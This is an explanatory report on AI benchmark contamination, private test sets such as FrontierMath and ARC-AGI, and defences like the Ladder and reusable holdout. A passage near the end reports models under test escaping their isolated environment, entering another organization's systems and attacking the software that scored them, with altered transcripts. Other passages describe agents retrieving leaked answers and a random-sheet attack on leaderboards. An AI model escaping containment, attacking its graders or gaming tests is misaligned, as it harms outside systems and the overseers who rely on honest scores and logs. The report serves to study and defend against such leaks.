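At the IMO in Shanghai in July 2026, an AI earned full marks for the first time. Chen (2026), in *RedNote's AI model is first to achieve flawless score at maths Olympiad*, reports that the model, dots-note-3.0, was the lightest of three that the Chinese social media company RedNote, or Xiaohongshu, was developing. Huawei also announced a perfect score for its system, Celia. Seven of the 666 human contestants earned full marks. The Standard's *AI catches up with humans to score 100 at top maths contest* reports that companies received the problems only after the students had finished and had to submit their answers within a time limit,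 and that RedNote said human help was strictly forbidden.

Other people soon got similar results from publicly available models. The investor Deedy Das tried the problems on four AI systems, including Moonshot's Kimi K3, and reported 42 points for each. Cline, a company that makes a coding agent, reported in *DeepSeek wins IMO Gold on 12 cents* that the small open-weight model DeepSeek V4 Flash scored 30, one point above the gold cutoff of 29. These informal tests are weaker evidence than the official entries because solutions may already have been online, but leaked answers are unlikely to explain all the results.

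### The K Prize and its 7.5% winner

Andy Konwinski, a co-founder of Databricks and Perplexity, launched the K Prize in December 2024. It offered $1 million to the first open-source AI to score above 90% on a contamination-free version of SWE-bench, the family of software repair tests that includes SWE-bench Verified (Konwinski, 2024, *Konwinski Prize*).

Entries for the first round of the K Prize closed on March 12, 2025, with 616 teams. The organizers then built the test from problems that programmers reported after that date on the code-sharing site GitHub. In *K Prize round one closed; what's next*, Konwinski (2025) promised to announce the first winners on June 11, but the announcement came on July 23. Waiting for new problems and turning them into a fair test took four months.

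Eduardo Rocha de Andrade, a Brazilian prompt engineer, won the challenge and $50,000 by solving 7.5% of the problems, Brandom reported in *A new AI coding challenge just published its first results* (2025). The top score on SWE-bench Verified at the time was 75%, according to All Global News' *AI Coding Challenge Results*.

Contamination probably explains some of the tenfold gap. OpenAI later found that models were more likely to pass SWE-bench Verified problems they had seen in training. But the two scores also come from different systems. Digital Watch's *New benchmark exposes limits of current AI tools* says that the K Prize was aimed at smaller models, while the leaders on SWE-bench Verified could use the largest commercial ones. The new problems may also have been harder, or less carefully checked. Running the winning system on SWE-bench Verified would have helped separate these explanations.

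In March 2025, Konwinski was planning another round, but no results from it seem to have appeared. The 7.5% score measures what small open models could do in early 2025 and is very weak evidence about current systems.

### Comparing old contests with new ones

MathArena came closer to measuring the effect of contamination by testing the same models on an old contest and a new one. A higher score on the old contest is weak evidence of contamination by itself, because the problems may have been easier that year. Balunovic and colleagues corrected for this using human results. Suppose students at a certain percentile got 65% on the 2024 AIME and 60% on the 2025 AIME. A model that got 60% on the 2025 contest should then get about 65% on the 2024 one, unless it had an advantage on the older problems.

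Many models scored above this prediction on the 2024 exam, often by 10 to 20 percentage points, or three to six of the 30 problems. One early version of QwQ scored about 40 points above it. The gap was much smaller for the Harvard-MIT Mathematics Tournament (HMMT), probably because it is less well known and its problems are less likely to be in training data. The correction assumes that differences in difficulty between years are the same for models as for students, which may not be true. An error in that assumption could plausibly explain a gap of a few points but is very unlikely to explain a 40-point gap.

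Balunovic and colleagues used an AI search agent to look for earlier versions of the new exam problems, and found that 8 from the 2025 AIME and 1 from the 2025 HMMT were already online in a similar form. Most of these were easy, and the team does not think they affected the overall results. If the earlier versions did help the models, they would have raised the 2025 scores and made the 2024 exam look less contaminated than it was.

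MathArena now takes its questions from recent research papers and runs models without internet access. Dekoninck and colleagues report that a model's scores on question sets from before and after its release are almost always very consistent. This makes it unlikely that memorizing the older sets raises scores much.

### New problems of familiar kinds

Even if a problem is secret, models may have practised many of the same kind. The IMO began in 1959, and its problems come from algebra, combinatorics, geometry and number theory. Contest geometry is regular enough that a computer can write the problems. A system called TongGeometry generated three problems that appeared in a Chinese national team qualifying exam and a top US olympiad in 2024, according to Peking University's *Chinese AI goes next level in geometry* (2026).

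Developers also prepare their systems for particular contests. Luong and Lockhart say that Google gave its 2025 model high-quality solutions to mathematics problems and some general tips for IMO problems. Such preparation can help with unseen problems, as the experiment with MuSR's short stories showed. Dekoninck and colleagues found a smaller effect when they trained a small model on almost 6,000 questions from older research papers. Its score on questions from newer papers rose by 2.8 percentage points, and its accuracy at telling true statements from false ones rose by 10.6 points. Some of that gain may have come from the larger model that wrote the example answers, rather than from practice with the type of question.

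People train on past papers too. Students who reach the IMO have usually spent years on them, and few people think this makes a gold medal meaningless. Human scores also show how hard the problems are for talented people who have practised. When only 7 of 666 contestants solve every problem, a system that does the same is very good at olympiad mathematics.

This reply is weaker if the score is meant to measure general mathematical ability. Students who win olympiads are usually good at easier mathematics too, but a model's abilities can be much more uneven. Claude Opus 4.6 had a nearly perfect score on the 2026 AIME but got only 47% on the USAMO, which requires proofs. It also got 72% on Math Kangaroo, a multiple-choice contest for schoolchildren that MathArena presented as images. Most people would find Kangaroo far easier than the AIME. GPT-5.5 scored 98.2% on the USAMO, but the more powerful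 ChatGPT 5.5 Pro solved only five of First Proof's ten research problems that June.

Anyone taking a contest also knows, as in First Proof, that a solution exists. To test models without that guarantee, MathArena created BrokenArXiv, where the task is to prove statements that recent papers show to be false. When it began in March 2026, models regularly claimed to have proved these statements. By August, GPT-6 Astra made no such claim in any of its 168 answers. It identified the statement as false in 77 and said in the other 91 that it could not find a proof.

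The scores have become less useful even as a measure of skill at contests. GPT-5.5 got 97% on both the AIME and HMMT in 2026, and several systems have full marks on the latest IMO, so these contests can no longer be used to rank the best systems. They can still help to compare smaller or cheaper models.

MathArena had tried to keep its problems difficult for models by collecting the hardest contest problems of 2025, keeping only those that four leading models failed on every attempt. This also selected for faulty problems, and at a late stage half of the 24 problems in the collection turned out to have mistakes that made them unsolvable. The best model has since reached 80% on the other 12.

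The project has now retired all its contest tests because of saturation and worries about contamination. Its hardest current test, ArXivLean, requires models to prove results from new papers in a form that a computer can check. Claude Opus 5.5 leads on the September 2026 set with 47.2%, while GPT-6.1 Sol, which leads on MathArena's other current tests, scores 35.8%.

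## How do private problem sets work, and who can see them?

Private sets need protection for much longer than contest problems, because their owners use them to test new models for years. How secret the problems are varies a lot. One AI company had most of the answers to FrontierMath, the best-known private set in mathematics, before the public knew the company was involved.

### Levels of access

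Most tests with a private part also have public examples. The examples show developers what the questions look like and what form an answer should take, and let outsiders judge how hard the test is. Like any published questions, they can become contaminated.

To test a commercial model on the private questions, the evaluator usually has to send them through the provider's service, as the GSM1k team did. The provider doesn't get the answers, but it could store the questions, pay experts to solve them and train its next model on their solutions. Zero data retention reduces this risk, though the evaluator still has to trust the provider to delete the questions.

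Evaluators can avoid the risk by running the model on their own machines without an internet connection. This works for open-weight models and for systems whose makers hand over everything needed to run them. Companies rarely do that with their best models, so the most secure tests usually leave out the strongest systems.

ARC-AGI, a series of abstract puzzle tests, uses all of these levels. In its first two versions, the solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and applies it to a new grid. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the tests, publishes some of the puzzles. It sends a semi-private set to commercial models through their providers' services, and reserves a private set for a Kaggle contest in which submitted systems run offline. ARC-AGI-2, released in 2025, has 120 puzzles in each of its public, semi-private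 and private evaluation sets. The foundation tried to make the three sets equally hard, so if a model does much better on the public puzzles, familiarity with them is a likely reason.

Humanity's Last Exam also has private questions, kept back to check whether models have become too closely fitted to the 2,500 published ones. Companies usually report only a score on the published questions. For example, OpenAI's September 2026 announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, lists 57.2% for that model and 65.0% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, both using tools. Search agents have found some of the exam's answers online, so a score on the private questions would make these figures easier to interpret.

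An evaluator gains little from running every test on its own machines if a developer already has the answers. The strictest arrangement is therefore to keep them from every developer. Whether that is possible depends on who paid for the problems and what the contract allows.

### Drawing questions from a large bank

A very large collection can limit the damage when providers see some of the questions. LLMEval, a Chinese testing project, has a bank of 220,000 questions for its LLMEval-Fair test, from sources such as university homework, exams and graduate entrance papers. The project obtained these sources as PDF and Word files rather than from public web pages. Each model gets 1,000 questions drawn at random, one at a time, and the project does not reuse questions when it tests another model from the same institution. By December 2025, it had tested nearly 60 models.

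A developer that stored all 1,000 questions from one test would have less than half a percent of the bank. Even if the project allowed repeats, a second random draw would repeat only four or five of them on average.

The cost is some extra noise, because each model takes a different exam. Suppose a model would get 80% on the whole bank, with each answer simply right or wrong. On a random 1,000 questions, its score would usually fall within about 2.5 points of that. A lead of one or two points over another model therefore means little. (LLMEval-Fair gives each answer between 0 and 3 marks, which makes the noise slightly smaller.)

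A bigger weakness is that the questions are not new. Teachers reuse homework and exam questions, students post them online, and textbooks contain close copies. The bank's size protects it against what providers learn from the tests, but not against what models had already learned elsewhere.

### How FrontierMath works

FrontierMath avoids that weakness by using original problems. Epoch AI announced it in November 2024, when older mathematics tests had become too easy to separate the leading models. More than 60 mathematicians helped write it, according to Sina's *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* (2026). The main collection has three tiers. Tier 1 roughly matches hard undergraduate or olympiad problems, Tier 2 suits advanced graduate students, and Tier 3 resembles the exploratory problems of early doctoral research.

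In July 2025, Epoch AI added 50 harder problems as Tier 4. Professors and postdoctoral researchers wrote most of them. Each author spent several weeks on a small research project and then turned the result into a question whose answer a computer could check.

According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, a model taking the test can reason and run Python code, using up to one million tokens per problem. It has to submit a short program that returns the answer, often a whole number or a formula. A correct answer earns one point, and a wrong or missing one earns nothing.

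Marking is therefore quick and cheap, whereas First Proof needs two or three experts to read every proof. But a model can get the answer without doing the mathematics the author intended. AI models had solved three Tier 4 problems by the time it came out, though Sina notes that they relied on correct assumptions without properly justifying them. Later models used numerical shortcuts to solve two problems by Jay Pantone of Marquette University, according to Epoch AI's *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4*.

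Original problems can also be related to published work, as First Proof's organizers found. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports that GPT-5.4 Pro solved one FrontierMath Tier 4 problem that no earlier model had solved, apparently by finding a 2011 preprint, unknown to the problem's author, that let it skip much of the work.

### Who owns the problems

OpenAI commissioned and owns 300 FrontierMath problems, according to Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*. It can see all the problems, and all the solutions except those for a held-out set of 50. Epoch AI can test any company's models and publish the scores, but it needs OpenAI's written permission to share the questions and answers with anyone else. OpenAI also commissioned the harder problems that became Tier 4.

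None of this was public when Epoch AI announced the benchmark. On December 20, 2024, OpenAI presented its o3 model and reported that it had solved just over 25% of FrontierMath, compared with less than 2% for earlier models. At about the same time, Epoch AI announced the partnership and acknowledged it in an updated version of its paper. But it did not explain that OpenAI owned the problems and could see most of the solutions until January 2025, after one of its contractors complained online that the mathematicians who wrote the problems had not been told about OpenAI's involvement.

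Those mathematicians had promised to keep the problems confidential. According to the complaint described in The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3*, most of them believed that only Epoch AI would use their work.

Epoch AI said its contract required OpenAI's permission to disclose the company's involvement publicly. It had asked for permission before the November announcement but received it only shortly before the o3 presentation. However, the contract allowed Epoch AI to tell contributors that an AI company was paying for the work, and many never heard even that. Tamay Besiroglu, its associate director, apologized and said Epoch AI should have pushed harder to be open with contributors.

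Besiroglu also said that OpenAI had verbally agreed not to train on the problems. Outsiders had no written agreement to read, and it is unclear what Epoch AI could have done if OpenAI had trained on them anyway.

Gary Marcus, a prominent sceptic of AI companies' claims, called the presentation of o3 "manipulative and disgraceful" in an interview quoted in *‘Manipulative and disgraceful’: OpenAI’s critics seize on math benchmarking scandal* (Meyer, 2025). He wanted OpenAI to reveal how much of a competitive advantage it had received and whether it had trained on the material directly or indirectly.

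Indirect use is the more serious worry, because a promise not to train on the problems does not clearly rule it out. A developer can test several experimental models on the problems and continue with the one that does best, without adding any of the problems to the training data. Hard problems with reliable answers are useful for this, and OpenAI's competitors did not have these ones. Some contributors might also have refused to help if they had known who would own their work, an objection that applies equally whether or not OpenAI misused the problems.

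Nat McAleese, a researcher at OpenAI, said that the company had not used FrontierMath to guide the development of o1 or o3 at all. It also had little time to do so, since it presented o3 only six weeks after Epoch AI announced the benchmark. Elliot Glazer, Epoch AI's lead mathematician, thought that the score was legitimate and that OpenAI had no incentive to lie about it. His claim about incentives is hard to accept, because a company launching a product gains from an impressive score. But OpenAI does have a reason not to train on the problems, since that would ruin a test its own researchers need.

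Glazer promised to settle the matter by testing o3 on problems that OpenAI had never seen. "This will be airtight," Glazer wrote in a comment quoted by Search Engine Journal. But the held-out set that Besiroglu had offered as a safeguard was still unfinished in January 2025, and OpenAI was going to receive its questions but not its solutions. No separate score for o3 on the held-out set seems to have appeared.

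Epoch AI tested the released version of o3 in April 2025, and it solved about 10% of the problems, Dataconomy (2025) reported. This result is not directly comparable with OpenAI's 25%. OpenAI had let o3 use far more computation, and the version it tested may have differed from the one it released. OpenAI had also used an earlier collection of 180 problems, while Epoch AI used 290, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)*.

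The low score is some evidence against cheating, even though it made OpenAI's announcement look inflated. OpenAI had the solutions to most of those 290 problems, and a model that had learned them thoroughly would have solved far more than 10%.

### Using held-out problems to look for an unfair advantage

A held-out set allows a more direct test of whether a developer's model has benefited from seeing the solutions. If it has, it should do better on the problems whose solutions the developer has than on the held-out ones. The comparison is simple if the two groups are equally hard, which the evaluator can arrange, on average, by choosing the held-out problems at random.

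If the groups may differ in difficulty, a competitor's model can serve as a control. Suppose the developer's model solves 60% of the problems whose solutions the developer has and 40% of the held-out ones. That looks suspicious. But if a competitor that has seen none of the solutions gets 50% and 30%, the held-out problems are probably just harder. The estimated advantage is the difference between the two gaps:

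advantage = (60 − 40) − (50 − 30) = 0 percentage points

Epoch AI has published the developer's half of this comparison for three OpenAI models. It tested models on 48 problems from the original version of Tier 4. OpenAI had the questions and solutions for 28 of them, and Epoch AI withheld both for the other 20. In Tiers 1–3, OpenAI had all 290 questions and the solutions to 237, and the other 53 solutions were held out.

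The GPT-5 Pro figures in the table come from Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* and count every problem the model solved in at least one of two runs.

| Model | Problems | Solved where OpenAI had the solutions | Solved where it did not |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Pro | Tier 4 | 3 of 28 (11%) | 5 of 20 (25%) |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | Tier 4 | 5 of 28 (18%) | 10 of 20 (50%) |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | Tier 4 | 7 of 28 (25%) | 11 of 20 (55%) |
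| GPT-5.4 Pro | Tiers 1–3 | 52% of 237 | 42% of 53 |

On Tier 4, all three models did better on the problems that OpenAI had not been given, the opposite of what cheating would produce. Epoch AI concluded from the GPT-5.2 Pro result that there was "no evidence of over-fitting". That is correct, but the result is also a reason to doubt that the two groups of problems are equally hard. If they were, and OpenAI had no advantage, a gap as large as GPT-5.2 Pro's would appear only about 3% of the time. The held-out problems may well be easier, which could hide a modest advantage for OpenAI on the others. The three models also faced the same problems and solved many of the same ones, so their results are not three independent tests.

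Scores for other companies' models on the same two groups would help settle this. Epoch AI tested Google's Gemini 2.5 Deep Think and xAI's Grok 4 Heavy alongside GPT-5 Pro, but its post gives the breakdown only for GPT-5 Pro.

On Tiers 1–3, GPT-5.4 Pro scored 10 points higher on the problems whose solutions OpenAI had than on the held-out problems. Epoch AI found that neither this gap nor the opposite gap on Tier 4 was statistically significant. But with only 53 held-out problems, a gap would have to be about 15 points to be significant, so the result is compatible with no advantage or with one of 10 or even 20 points. OpenAI had the questions for both groups, so the comparison can detect a benefit from having the solutions but not from having the questions.

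The best evidence against large-scale cheating is that the models failed many of the problems. GPT-5.4 Pro had clearly not memorized the collection, since it missed three-quarters of the Tier 4 problems whose solutions OpenAI had and nearly half of those in Tiers 1–3.

Comparisons of this kind cannot show whether OpenAI used the problems to choose between experimental models. If doing so produced a model that was better at mathematics in general, its scores would rise on both groups of problems, and the gap between them would stay the same. The score would be an accurate measure of the model's ability, but OpenAI would still have had a tool that its competitors lacked.

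### From 2% to 98%

Leading models solved less than 2% of FrontierMath at first. Terence Tao, one of several Fields medalists who helped with the benchmark, expected the hardest problems to remain unsolved by AI for several years. By October 2025, AI models had solved 57% of the problems in the main collection at least once, counting every run of every model. Epoch AI's *Less than 70 percent of FrontierMath is within reach for today’s models* estimated that the models of the time would solve less than 70% of them, however many times they were run.

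Scores on Tier 4 stayed low only slightly longer. The top score was about 5% when the tier came out in July 2025. GPT-5 Pro raised it to 13% that autumn, GPT-5.2 Pro then reached 31%, and GPT-5.4 Pro reached 38% in March 2026.

Scores after June 2026 are not strictly comparable with these, because Epoch AI corrected or removed many faulty problems that month. The full benchmark now has 338 problems, 43 of them in Tier 4. Two of the Tier 4 problems are public, which leaves 41 for testing. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 83.0% on the corrected Tier 4, and in September GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6%, or 40 of the 41 problems.

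OpenAI published these two scores, on a test that it had paid for. Its table also gives 87.8% for Claude Fable 5, while Sina reports 90.2%, a difference of one problem. Anthropic did not have OpenAI's access to the solutions, so a model can evidently get close to the top score without it. It is now almost impossible to test whether access helped with the last few problems, because a model that solves 40 out of 41 can't do much better on one group of problems than on the other.

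GPT-6 Astra also solved the last Tier 4 problem that no model had solved, one of Pantone's. Pantone said that this time the solution was close to the intended one and did not rely on a numerical shortcut. Epoch AI now considers Tier 4 saturated, meaning its problems can no longer distinguish between the best models. Epoch AI had once suggested on its website that AI might not solve some of the problems for decades.

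### What reuse costs

The main advantage of a private set is that good problems, once written, can be reused in many tests. First Proof, by contrast, needs new research from mathematicians for every round of ten problems. FrontierMath has hundreds of problems, and Epoch AI could test each new model on them soon after its release, or sometimes before. Because the problems stayed mostly the same until June 2026, the rise in Tier 4 scores from 5% to 38% reflects better models rather than different problems.

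But a private set becomes less useful as models improve, even if no questions leak. This happened even faster with ARC-AGI-3, which puts models into unfamiliar games without instructions, than with Tier 4. When ARC-AGI-3 came out, every leading model scored below 1%. By September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the standard testing software and 99.9% with an OpenAI adapter that preserves the model's hidden reasoning between steps (Buntz, 2026, *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark...*). Keeping a test private doesn't help determine which of these scores is the fairer measure.

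Each test also makes a private set a little less secret. Epoch AI ran GPT-5 Pro and GPT-5.2 Pro on Tier 4 by hand through the ChatGPT website, so it had to send OpenAI the questions it was otherwise withholding. Epoch AI kept the solutions, but from then on, its claim that OpenAI did not have the held-out questions depended on how OpenAI handled the data from those conversations. Repeated testing also gives developers more chances to adjust their models to a particular set.

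People outside the test also have to trust the owner. *Don't over-update on FrontierMath results* argues that the public cannot tell what a rise in score from 30% to 60% would mean. The model might have become much better at reasoning, or it might just have solved the rest of the problems that turned out to be unexpectedly simple. Epoch AI has published 12 of its 338 problems, which show readers the style but not how many easy ones remain.

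Epoch AI's newer test, FrontierMath Erdős, needs no secrecy. Burnham's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* explains that Thomas Bloom, a mathematician who maintains a website of Erdős's problems, chose ones that were still open in August 2026. The questions are public, no developer can own the answers because nobody has them, and a computer checks every proof. But four of the first five models scored zero, so the test could not rank those four. Comparing them requires questions that people can already answer, and somebody has to keep those answers secret.

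## How does withheld material leak?

Keeping answers secret is difficult because many people and systems handle each test question. Authors consult chatbots, organizers try out problems on commercial models, and contributors talk to colleagues. During the test, the model's provider receives every question, and the model may search the web for answers. Afterwards, developers can learn something about the test from the scores alone.

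Some tests are contaminated even without a leak. *Benchmark Contamination* (Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato, 2026) gives the example of a private medical test based on published case reports, which are already on the web.

### Authors and their colleagues

First Proof's problems were supposed to be unpublished, but parts of two of the ten answers in the first round turned out to be online.

Martin Hairer, who contributed Question 1, had posted a short note with a rough sketch of the proof on a personal homepage. When Abouzaid and colleagues tried the question on ChatGPT 5.2 Pro, it quoted the note and wrongly described it as a detailed proof. The note helped little, because the model cited the claim without proving it, but a more capable system might have filled in the missing steps.

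Question 10 was to find an efficient way to fit a model to a large table of data with missing entries. The best AI answer needed less computation than the solution by Tamara Kolda, who wrote the question, because it used an idea she had not thought of. Kolda then searched for the idea and found it in a 2016 paper. She would probably have missed the paper in an earlier search, because she did not yet know what to look for.

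Authors can also leak a problem by working on it with a chatbot, which may give the provider both the question and the proof. For the second round of First Proof, Abouzaid and colleagues asked contributors not to discuss their problems with any AI system before publication, except under zero data retention. They had to rely on contributors to comply, and the request may have come too late for some. The group behind Problem 5 had finished its proof in January 2026, two months before the round was announced.

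Leaks through conversation are harder to prevent than leaks through software. Contributors to First Proof's second round promised not to work or consult for AI companies between March and September 2026. The schedule also limited how many people knew the answers, because the 30 referees did not meet until June 4, three days after the last system had finished. In October, First Proof again finished testing before the referees met.

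### Screening problems on commercial models

The easiest way for organizers to find out whether current models can already solve a problem is to test it on them, but this sends the problem to the companies that run the models. When Abouzaid and colleagues did this for the first round, they turned off the setting that lets Google and OpenAI train on users' conversations. The companies still stored the conversations, Google for 3 days and OpenAI for 30.

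Both limits had exceptions. As Abouzaid and colleagues read the terms of service, OpenAI could keep a conversation longer once it had removed the link to the user, and Google could keep conversations for up to three years if its human reviewers had read them.

The companies did not receive the authors' answers, so they could have gained at most a few weeks' head start on the questions, and there is no sign that either company used it.

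In the second round, the trials ran under zero data retention through OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to different companies' models. This protected the problems better but weakened the screening, because it excluded ChatGPT 5.5 Pro. If that model had taken part, the organizers might have dropped some of the five problems it later solved, such as the Möbius band problem, which it solved by adapting a published proof. The June scores were therefore probably higher than they would have been with less secrecy.

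### What the provider can store during the test

The test itself exposes the questions again. First Proof could accept this because it published all its problems on June 10, nine days after testing ended, but the owner of a private set has no such date to wait for. (If a developer owns the problems, as OpenAI does with many of FrontierMath's, limits on storage are beside the point.)

A pilot from August 2026 suggests a way to test a commercial model without showing its provider the questions. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) describes how the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) tested Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite inside a secure enclave, a sealed-off part of a computer that even the machine's operator should not be able to read. AVERI used prompts from a safety test that nobody had used before.

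Both sides first received proof from the hardware of which program it was running, so that each could approve the code. AVERI's encrypted prompts and Google's encrypted model then went into the enclave, and only AVERI could decrypt and grade the answers. This kept the questions hidden from Google and the model's parameters hidden from AVERI. Both sides still had to trust the hardware and the program they had approved. It is also unclear how easily the method would extend to a much larger model, or to an agent that has to send web requests out of the enclave.

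### Answers that models find during the test

To measure how often models find leaked answers through web search, Han and colleagues at the data company Scale AI ran three Perplexity search agents on public tests and recorded every page the agents retrieved. They counted a question as contaminated if the agent retrieved a copy from Hugging Face, a site where researchers share datasets.

AI agents found copies of the test they were taking on Hugging Face for about 3.4% of the questions in Humanity's Last Exam, about 1% in SimpleQA (short factual questions), and between 1.9% and 4.2% in GPQA (hard science questions). Hugging Face lets owners restrict who can download a dataset, but anyone with access can post an open copy. The agents found an open copy of Humanity's Last Exam that someone else had uploaded.

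The agents were more accurate on the contaminated questions from Humanity's Last Exam, but those questions might have been easier. To check, Han and colleagues blocked Hugging Face and reran those questions. Accuracy fell by about 15%. Since only 3.4% of the exam's questions were affected, the copies on Hugging Face added at most about half a point to the overall score. That is small, though the researchers note that a single point can change the ranking on this exam.

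The total effect of leaks is probably larger. When the researchers limited the search to pages from before each test's release, scores on Humanity's Last Exam and SimpleQA fell, which suggests that later pages on other sites had helped too. Some of those pages may have contained legitimate information rather than leaked answers. Agents also differed a lot in how often they opened Hugging Face. Those from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI almost never did, perhaps because their search tools could not read its dataset pages.

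Older tests leak more because people have had longer to copy them. Wang and colleagues examined six medical tests, mainly with an open agent called Tongyi Deep Research. The agent came across the answers to nearly a quarter of the questions in MedMCQA, which uses questions from medical entrance exams, and about 1% of those in the newer MedXpertQA. Leakage also depends on the agent. On MedQA, another set of exam questions, Tongyi found leaked answers for under 3% of the questions, while Google's Gemini Deep Research visited pages with both question and answer for 60 of 100 sampled questions.

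Wang and colleagues conclude that such leaks can raise scores by up to 4%, based on 149 biology and chemistry questions in Humanity's Last Exam. That figure appears to be the difference between the agent's score on all 149 questions (24.8%) and its score on the 77 where its searches turned up no sign of the test (20.8%). Those 77 may just have been harder. The agent found an explicit answer to only three of the 149 questions, so copied answers can account for about two percentage points at most.

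Estimates of leakage also depend heavily on how researchers define a leak. In *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026), web searches for 513 questions from MMLU, a popular multiple-choice test, returned the correct answer for 25.3% of them. But a short answer can easily turn up by chance on an unrelated page. When the results also had to share a substantial part of the question's wording, the figure fell to 13.8%.

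Truly withheld answers are not online, so First Proof lets systems search the web, as mathematicians do in their own work. Three of the five systems in its October round had web search turned on, according to Jiang and colleagues. First Proof's *Third Batch* (2026) links to the systems' logs, which help readers check where an answer came from. El Lahib, Xia and colleagues confirm in *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval* (2026) that filtering search results by date is not enough to prevent leaks in backtests.

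Even without internet access, a model can find answers in the test's own files. A software repair task, for instance, may include the project's later history, which contains the fix. Instructions not to look for answers work only if the model obeys, so Angulo and colleagues do not count them as a safeguard, though Abouzaid and colleagues used them in some of their trials in February.

A model may also break out of the test environment. Angulo and colleagues report that in July 2026, models OpenAI was testing on hacking tasks escaped their isolated environment and got into another organization's systems. OpenAI had deliberately relaxed the models' safety settings. OpenAI first said the models had reached an answer key, but independent investigators concluded that they were attacking the software that scored them. The investigators also found that the transcripts had changed, so the logs alone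 would not have established what happened.

The owner of a test therefore cannot guarantee that a score is clean. Whoever runs the test has to check each run and report what the model could access and what it looked up. Angulo and colleagues had two people review 41 documents that report test results, mostly from AI companies and research papers. None dealt with every kind of contamination, although the reviewers often disagreed about how to classify what they read.

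### What scores alone give away

A test can lose its value even if nobody ever sees a question. Suppose a developer has 27 versions of a model, all of which would answer exactly half of all possible questions of a certain kind. The developer tries them on a test with 50 such questions. Luck will spread the scores around 50%, with a standard error of

√(0.5 × 0.5 / 50) ≈ 7.1 percentage points

If the scores vary independently, the highest of 27 will average about 2.0 standard errors, or 14 points, above the true score. The developer can then announce 64% for a model whose real ability is 50%, without having cheated in any ordinary sense. On a test with 1,000 questions, the excess would be only about 3 points.

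Versions of the same model usually do well on the same questions, so their scores tend to rise and fall together. If the scores have a correlation of 0.5, the excess on the 50-question test drops from 14 points to 10. Choosing the highest scorer makes sense if some versions really are better than others, but its score will still be too high on average.

The number 27 comes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. In *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), Singh, Nan and colleagues found that Meta had privately tested 27 variants there before releasing Llama 4, and that companies could choose which results to publish. The 14-point figure does not apply directly to Chatbot Arena, because ratings there are based on far more than 50 votes and the variants probably differed in ways that voters noticed. But publishing only the best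 result inflates a rating for the same reason. Singh and colleagues recommended limiting the number of private variants and banning companies from withdrawing scores.

A determined developer can extract much more by combining the scores from many submissions. Avrim Blum and Moritz Hardt describe one such attack in *The Ladder* (2015). On a test with 1,000 yes-or-no questions, the attacker submits a sheet of random answers. If the score is above 50%, the attacker keeps the sheet, and if it is below, the attacker reverses every answer. Each sheet is now slightly better than chance on this test. After 1,000 sheets, the attacker takes the majority answer to each question and scores about 79% without knowing anything about the subject.

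### The Ladder and the reusable holdout

Blum and Hardt's remedy, the Ladder, limits what a leaderboard reveals to each participant. The organizer chooses a step size, say 2 points, then scores each new entry privately and compares the result with the participant's best displayed score. If the new score is more than one step higher, the leaderboard shows it, rounded to the nearest multiple of the step. Otherwise, the displayed score stays the same.

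For example, a first entry that scores 50.3% appears as 50%. A second that scores 51.5% leaves the displayed score at 50%, so the participant learns only that it was no more than 2 points better. A third that scores 52.7% appears as 52%. The attack with random sheets now fails, because almost every sheet produces the same response.

The mathematical guarantee depends on how rarely the display changes. With a step of size η (as a fraction of the full score), it can change at most about 1/η times, so participants can receive only a limited number of different histories of feedback. This limits how closely they can adapt their entries to the test. A small step reveals more, while a large step hides real improvements. With the best compromise, the error in the displayed best score, for k entries and n questions, is at most roughly

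(ln(kn) / n)^(1/3)

Leaving out a constant factor, this comes to about 11 points for 27 entries on a test with 10,000 questions, and only 12 points for 10,000 entries. The Ladder therefore protects a large test even against very many entries. For 27 entries on a 50-question test, the formula gives 52 points, which is too large to be a useful guarantee. These are all worst cases, and the usual error should be much smaller.

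Dwork, Feldman and colleagues proposed a more flexible method in *The reusable holdout* (2015). The developer has a practice set, and the organizer has a private set of the same kind. The organizer compares each new model's scores on the two sets. If they differ by less than a threshold, the organizer reports only the practice score, which the developer already knew. If they differ by more, the organizer reports the private score with a small random amount added. The organizer can do this only a fixed number of times before needing new private questions.

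Suppose the threshold is 4 points. If a model scores 62% on the practice set and 60% on the private set, the developer sees 62%. A model that scores 75% and 61% has probably learned quirks of the practice set, so the developer sees a figure close to 61% and uses up part of the budget. The organizer also adds some randomness to the threshold, so no single private question has much effect on what the developer sees, and the developer cannot work out the answers one by one.

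This method suits tests with matched public and private parts, such as ARC-AGI-2. But if models have learned the public questions in training, they will always score far higher on the public part than on the private one, and each entry will use up some of the budget. The method works best when models have seen few of the public questions in training, which is hard to ensure for anything on the internet.

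### Detecting a leak afterwards

Test files can carry a marker that helps detect leaks, usually a long random code with a request not to train on the text. Developers can search their training data for the code and remove any file that contains it. Outsiders can give a model the start of the code and see whether it completes the rest, which it is very unlikely to do by chance. BIG-bench, a large collection of language tasks from 2022, uses such a marker.

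Marker codes work only if developers cooperate, and they are easily lost. Someone who copies a question into a forum or rewords it will usually leave out the code. A provider that stores the questions during a test won't get the code either, unless the tester includes it in the prompt. A model may have learned the code from a page that discusses it, without seeing the test. A model that can't complete the code may still have learned from the test questions.

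Statistical tests look for signs that a model was trained on a particular text, most often an unusually high probability for its words. But a model also gives a high probability to predictable text that it was never trained on. *The Poisoned Chalice of LLM Evaluation Report* (Katzy, Al-Kaswan and colleagues, 2026) describes a competition to develop better tests, in which entrants had to identify which files of computer code had been in a model's training data. The organizers used models with public training data, so they knew the right answers, and removed files that entrants could have classified from simple differences in vocabulary.

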